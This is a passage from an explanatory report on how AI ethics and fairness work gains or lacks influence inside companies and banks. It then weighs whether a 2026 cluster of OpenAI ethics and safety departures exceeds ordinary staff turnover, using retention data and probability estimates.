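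A senior sponsor matters because product managers usually control the time and money for work such as relabelling a dataset or testing a model on different groups of users. The researchers also interviewed a director at a large company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said fairness problems rarely came up, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. The fairness team could not make him listen without an order from someone senior to them both.

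The ethicist's reporting line affects who that sponsor is likely to be. Metcalf and colleagues found companies choosing between executives whose work is mainly internal, such as the chief technology officer, and those who also answer to people outside the company, such as the chief executive or the chief lawyer. A technology chief can get ethical advice into a design. A lawyer is more likely to care about the advice because of the possible damage to the company, but may lose interest in a harm that is legal and attracts no publicity.

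Several of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted formal authority to require changes before a launch, which would reduce the need for a sponsor. But such authority is uncomfortable for someone without protection. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to find a serious problem just before a launch and have to blow the whistle. He was not senior enough to make that decision safely, and nobody acknowledged the strain. Many interviewees mentioned Gebru.

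Metrics are a more ambiguous source of influence. Companies judge teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and an employee who misses them may lose a promotion. The same man had once been advised that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics target would change everything. But a target has to measure the right thing. An intern at a company that made its money from users' attention had to prove that it would lose more by letting harmful material spread than by slowing it. He never saw strong enough evidence. Because the company didn't require similar proof before pursuing more engagement, most cases were decided in advance.

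Engineers often asked ethics staff what score their model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. As in Bakalar's fairness paper, somebody has to set that score first. If nobody has the authority to set it, the engineers have a tool but don't know what score to aim for.

Frequent reorganisations weakened the influence ethics workers had built up. An ethics worker without formal power depends on knowing which engineers will listen and which managers can provide funding, and has to start again when those people move. The intern had three bosses in three months. Bakalar may have had similar difficulties during OpenAI's reorganisations, though neither she nor the company has mentioned any.

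These are small studies of people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, or the most frustrated people may have been unable to speak. The interviews are good evidence of how ethics work fails but weak evidence of how often it does. Successes are also harder to find because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, companies rarely discuss products they decided not to launch.

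Conditions seem to have improved since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. In the early ones, individual enthusiasts did most of the work, and some developers discovered biases "by happenstance". Studies from 2023 onwards more often describe specialised jobs, regular fairness tests and standard documentation. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, and most of the evidence is what practitioners told interviewers about themselves. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. Still, the change appears across many companies and research groups, so it is probably real.

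### Banks, where the law requires the work

Fair lending laws forbid discrimination, so American lenders have been testing automated decisions for it for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers. Every interviewee at an institution covered by these laws described a designated unit for this testing, which companies not covered by them often lack.

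The interviewees said openly that they did the reviews because of legal risk. A lawyer at one lender said that without it "we wouldn't even do this review". Staff worried most about a visit from examiners, who can inspect a bank's records even when nobody has complained, and much less about private lawsuits.

A simple calculation shows why inspections would have this effect. Suppose a fairer model would cost a bank $2 million in profit, and the penalty for being caught with the unfair one would be $20 million. If the chance of being caught is 5%, the expected penalty is 0.05 × $20 million = $1 million, and an executive interested only in profit keeps the unfair model. If regular inspections raise the chance to 30%, the expected penalty is $6 million and the same executive switches to the fairer model, even though the fairness staff's advice hasn't changed.

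Even so, the staff usually can't insist on a less discriminatory model. When they find that a model disadvantages a protected group, they are supposed to look for a fairer one that performs about as well, but the business side commonly decides what counts as "about as well". In the invented example below, the performance score measures how well the model separates people who repay their loans from people who don't, and a perfect score is 1.

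| | Original model | Fairer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Performance score | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| White applicants approved | 60% | 60% |
| Black applicants approved | 42% | 51% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 42 ÷ 60 = 0.70 | 51 ÷ 60 = 0.85 |

The alternative halves the gap in approvals and lowers the performance score by 2%. A lender that tolerates a 2% loss would adopt it, but Black and colleagues heard of firms that tolerated none, and of model builders who rejected a score of 0.49 because it was not 0.50. Two interviewees thought this unjust. One pointed out that a lender might let an ageing model lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance before retraining it, and asked why a loss of that size became unacceptable only when accepting it would reduce discrimination.

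An executive who rejects the fairer model takes on the legal risk. In the best programmes, staff searched through thousands of possible models, while other lenders did little beyond preparing documents to satisfy an examiner. A fairness team whose influence comes from the regulator can also lose much of it through political change, without any decision by the bank. After the interviews, the US consumer finance regulator removed liability for unintentional discrimination from its main rule on the subject, although courts have consistently read the underlying law as covering it.

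Regulation without inspections seems to have less effect. Deng and colleagues describe a few earlier studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare in which companies formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to run them. AI companies now have some legal duties related to catastrophic risks, but no regulator routinely examines how they decide what a chatbot should tell a lonely user.

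### Spreading the work or naming an owner

The most persuasive reason to spread ethics work across product teams, as with merging OpenAI's safety teams with research, is that the work can start earlier. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had their best experiences when they joined a project while it was still an idea. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who compared several possible AI products at once, weighing ethical risks alongside commercial goals, and rejected some mainly on ethical grounds. Having other ideas to choose from probably helped, because they could drop one without giving up the project.

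The best evidence of the harm separation can do comes from the banks. Many lenders keep the people who build models apart from those who test for discrimination, partly so that nobody can slip an applicant's race into a model. Some lenders did not let the builders see the test results. An engineer described colleagues who had to change a model without knowing what was wrong with it. Several interviewees found the arrangement deeply frustrating, and some left their jobs over it. A few lenders have begun letting builders run limited tests themselves.

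Ali and colleagues also found that some product teams treated ethics as somebody else's problem, a habit Bakalar had warned against. These teams tried to hand over all the ethics work, even when only they understood the model.

However, teams can treat ethics as someone else's responsibility even when their company has no ethicist. In *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), professionals reported that departments did not want responsibility for complying with AI rules and thought another department should take it. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) found that companies that divide oversight among many units often have no single route for raising concerns about a risky project. A unit may deal with a failure without telling the others, which can then repeat it.

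Some staff also resist ethics work when asked to take part in it. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes researchers joining a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. The researchers expected to improve the tools, but found that the bigger obstacle was practitioners who saw little reason to use them. The study covers only one organisation. It already had a governance team, so making a team responsible had not been enough to solve the problem, though without that team nobody might have noticed it.

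The strongest evidence for giving this work a named owner again comes from banks, which have done it the longest and have assigned it to a designated unit. The evidence is not conclusive, because the law led banks both to create the units and to run the tests, and they might have run the tests without the units. Nobody appears to have compared similar companies with and without a named owner.

The two approaches suit different parts of the job. Once a company has agreed on a fairness test and a passing score, every product team can run the test without a philosopher's help. Somebody still has to choose the score, notice when it no longer suits the product, and tell an executive when a team refuses to meet it. Metcalf and colleagues warn that procedures alone can make the need for this judgment harder to see. They cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* disaster and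 found that engineers and managers at NASA followed their own risk procedures responsibly and, over the years, came to accept warning signs as normal.

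## How the departures compare with ordinary staff turnover

OpenAI lost senior people from many parts of the company in 2026, and its competitors were losing senior people too. Some of the exits from ethics and safety might have happened at any AI company growing this fast.

### Departures outside safety

Business Insider counted thirteen senior departures from OpenAI in 2026 by 21 August. Chris Malone, the head of data centres, became the fourteenth, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. Other totals differ because they cover different ranks and periods. The Next Web counted seven senior departures or replacements since April. In *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 counted at least eleven by 13 July, including people who ran single projects.

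The best-known exits were on the business side. Fidji Simo, Sam Altman's deputy, stepped down in July for health reasons after a period of leave, and stayed on as an adviser. Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer until April, announced on 11 August that he was leaving to "start something new", according to Forlini's *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (2026). The news that Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, was also leaving came two days later. She wrote that she wanted to pursue other opportunities, according to Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026).

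Other exits came as OpenAI closed or absorbed projects. Kevin Weil, Bill Peebles and Srinivas Narayanan announced on the same Friday in April that they were leaving. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI was shutting down side projects to concentrate on its main products before a possible stock market listing. Peebles had run Sora, a video app that OpenAI had closed. Weil had run OpenAI for Science, and a spokesperson said its work would go directly to the groups that develop models, products and infrastructure.

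OpenAI later gave much the same reason for merging safety with research and for having no single owner of ethics. So it was breaking up specialist units in other fields too, and is less likely to have singled out ethics and safety. But losing independence matters more for a safety team than for a science team.

Malone, like Johannes Heidecke, left after a reorganization. OpenAI had split up Malone's responsibilities and had him report to a vice-president instead of to Greg Brockman. He gave no reason for leaving either.

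### Strategy, weak leaders and the listing

Two unnamed people explained the exits to Axios in August. One told the outlet about Brockman's plan to overtake Anthropic, and the other said the departures were seen as "a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership". Axios did not report who saw them that way or which leaders had underperformed.

The claim about weak leaders is hard to apply to the people who left. Simo had health problems. Under Dresser, OpenAI's business customer base grew to two million users, and internal messages put July's growth in that part of the company at 32%, according to TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026). Neither source applied the claim to the ethics or safety staff, and there is no public record of OpenAI criticising the work of Bakalar, Joshua Achiam, Heidecke or Sandhini Agarwal.

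Brockman presented the executive changes as a shift in the company's focus. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the attention on OpenAI meant "every departure gets scrutinized in a way that it doesn't otherwise". TechRadar treats this as a denial of Axios' account, but a company can be under unusual scrutiny and still be replacing its leaders on purpose.

The planned stock market listing could have contributed to the departures. Companies often change managers before they go public, partly because investors want executives who can forecast revenue and meet the forecast. 智东西 considers such changes common but their number and range at OpenAI unusual even for Silicon Valley. The listing explains a new sales chief much better than a vacant ethics post. If anything, a company answering questions from state attorneys general would want to show investors that its safety leadership is stable.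 TechCentral.ie reported that the executive exits were already making investors uneasy.

Money is a more plausible link. Employees of a private company can usually sell shares only when the company allows it, and OpenAI had recently run a buyout. Two former employees told Forlini that many people, including some outside leadership, had made around $10 million from the buyouts. Someone with that much money can afford to leave a job they are tired of. This could apply to Achiam or Heidecke, who had both worked at OpenAI for years, but is less likely to apply to Bakalar, who had little time to earn shares. Nobody has reported that any of the three sold shares.

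But a listing also gives people a reason to stay until their shares are easy to sell. TechCentral.ie noted that Dresser might be giving up substantial compensation by leaving early. The incentive to stay weakened in August, when the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner, having originally aimed for 2026. The four ethics and safety leaders had left by then, so the announcement cannot explain their decisions, although senior staff may have guessed that the date would slip.

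Competitors were also offering their own shares. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that some researchers wanted equity in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company listed, and that some worried AI would soon do more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. Both are reasons to change jobs in mid-2026 that are unrelated to how OpenAI treats safety.

### How long staff stay at AI companies

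The best public comparison of how well AI companies keep their staff comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses employment data. It calculated the share of employees who were still at each company two years after joining. The last column below converts these shares into yearly losses, assuming people leave at the same rate in both years. OpenAI kept 67% of the group after two years, which is about 0.82 × 0.82, so it kept 82% each year and lost 18%.

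| Company | Still there after two years | Equivalent loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

These people joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figures therefore describe an OpenAI much smaller than it is now. They also depend on LinkedIn profiles, which can be out of date, as Bakalar's was in August.

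SignalFire (2026) did not update the figures for individual AI laboratories, but found that twelve large technology companies were losing about 9% of their engineers and about 13% of their sales and design staff a year. OpenAI's higher rate of 18% is not directly comparable because it comes from the older figures, which covered only recent recruits, and recent recruits generally leave sooner than established employees.

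Newer data come from Zeki, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that in 2025, OpenAI hired 5.7 of them for every one who left, compared with 22 at Anthropic and 3 at Meta. A company can raise this ratio by hiring faster, so it is not a retention rate.

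The ratio of hires to departures can be converted into a rough annual attrition rate. Nolan also reports that OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year. At this ratio, a team of 100 that grew by 97 would have hired about 118 people and lost 21. The team would have averaged about 150 people over the year, so it would have lost roughly 14%. The estimate combines a growth rate measured since 2022 with a ratio for 2025, so it could easily be off by several percentage points, but it is close to SignalFire's 18%.

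Neither dataset counts senior leaders separately, and Zeki excludes managers and executives. Leaders at OpenAI have probably left faster than the average employee. Sherwood News reported that after the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, many of the company's most important people left, while most of the staff at the time seemed to stay.

Business Insider listed thirteen exits in less than eight months, or about twenty a year. That would be an annual turnover of 25% if OpenAI had 80 such leaders, and 10% if it had 200. OpenAI does not publish how many leaders it has at that level, so lists of departures alone don't give a turnover rate.

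### The chance of four exits in a year

A simple calculation can show roughly how surprising the ethics and safety exits were. Its assumptions are that OpenAI has eight senior posts in ethics and safety, that each has a 25% chance of losing its holder in a given year (an average stay of about four years), and that one person's departure does not affect anyone else's.

The probability of exactly *k* exits is

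C(8, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* posts from eight. This gives 10.0% for no exits, 26.7% for one, 31.1% for two and 20.8% for three. Together these make 88.6%, so the chance of four or more is about 11%. At a yearly rate of 33%, it rises to about 25%.

Four exits in a year, like those of Bakalar, Achiam, Heidecke and Agarwal, would therefore be somewhat unlucky but not remarkable. A company in this position could expect such a year once or twice a decade at the lower rate and about one year in four at the higher rate.

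It is much harder to explain why all four left in July. A 25% chance of leaving in a year is equivalent to about 2.4% in a month. The chance that exactly three of the eight leave in one particular month is

56 × 0.0237³ × 0.9763⁵ ≈ 0.07%

and the possibility of four or more hardly changes it. Nobody picked out July in advance, however, and a cluster in March would have attracted just as much attention. The fairer figure is the chance of three or more exits in at least one of the twelve months, which is about 0.8%, or one year in 120. For four or more it is only about 0.02%. Using three is the more cautious choice, since it allows for one of the four having left in July by coincidence.

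The results depend heavily on the assumptions.

| Senior posts | Yearly chance of each holder leaving | Four or more exits in the year | Three or more in some month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18% (SignalFire's figure for OpenAI staff) | 4% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 25% | 11% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 33% | 25% | 2% |
| 16 | 25% | 60% | 7% |

At every yearly rate in the table, the total number of exits is unremarkable, but having three of them in one month is much less likely. If the number of posts is doubled, four exits become more likely than not, and three in one month no longer seems extraordinary.

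Using a high rate is also somewhat circular. If safety leaders leave OpenAI quickly because they find the job impossible, a rate based on their past departures will make the next ones look normal. A yearly total that is ordinary for OpenAI can still be a sign of a problem.

The 2024 departures were harder to explain as ordinary turnover. By Daniel Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen by almost half, and Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left, including co-founder John Schulman. At a turnover rate of 18% a year, a group would take about three years to shrink that much, even if nobody was replaced.

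### Choosing whom to count

Even with better inputs, the calculation would have another weakness, because journalists noticed several departures first and then described the group they belonged to. A narrower definition of safety would exclude a futurist and an ethicist, leaving only Heidecke and Agarwal.

A broader definition would add more names. Dylan Scandinaro gave up the Preparedness job at about the same time but stayed at the company. If he counts as a fifth exit from the same eight posts, the probability of such a year falls from 11% to about 3%. Andrea Vallone left late in 2025, but *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) mentioned her move to Anthropic in mid-January, so a careless count for 2026 could include her too. David Robinson resigned in October. Anyone who adds him should also add the people of similar rank who stayed, who are easy to overlook because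 news articles rarely cover employees who keep their jobs.

Reporters could have chosen other groups. In *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, Hinchliffe (2026) looked at four prominent women the company had recruited and found that only Friar was still in her original role. 智东西 picked out three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, who had all left for Meta. If there were ten such groups, each with a 0.8% chance of producing a cluster of departures in a given year, at least one would do so in about 8% of years. That is still fairly unlikely, but it is about ten times the chance for a single group.

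### What a shared cause could be

Even after these allowances, the July exits were probably not four independent events. If people leave independently, the chance of such a cluster is 0.8%. Any cause that affected several of them at once would make a cluster more likely, so the 0.8% does not imply a 99% chance that the exits were a protest.

People at AI companies often leave together for reasons unrelated to safety. In August, Jeff Dean and three other senior researchers left Google DeepMind to found a start-up. Nolan reported that two of John Jumper's colleagues from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, soon followed him to Anthropic. The three April exits from OpenAI came as the company closed side projects. Employees may also wait for the same share sale and then resign within weeks of each other.

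Each possible cause would produce a somewhat different pattern of exits. A share sale should lead people to leave from every department, mostly those who had been there long enough to own a lot of shares. A change of business strategy should mainly lead to exits from sales and products. The merger of safety with research should lead to exits among people whose jobs it changed, and Heidecke is the only one of the four known to be in that group. A dispute over safety should lead to exits mainly among people who worked on safety, and some of them would probably give the dispute as their reason for leaving.

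None of these explanations fits all the evidence. Simo, Lightcap, Dresser and Malone all left or announced their exits within about two months of the safety leaders, which suggests a company-wide cause. Former employees described a "pressure cooker" culture of rapid hiring and firing, according to TechCentral.ie, which could wear people out in any department. But the holders of half of the assumed eight ethics and safety posts left in one month, and OpenAI is unlikely to have lost half of all its senior leaders. The causes may also have differed from person to person. The merger may have prompted one resignation, and a share sale may have made another easier.

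Knowing when the four decided to leave would help more than a better estimate of the probabilities. Judging by his farewell note, Achiam may have decided well before the July changes. If Bakalar and Agarwal gave notice only after learning of the merger, the merger would be a much stronger explanation for their exits. If they resigned in the spring, the cluster would partly reflect when their notice periods ended.
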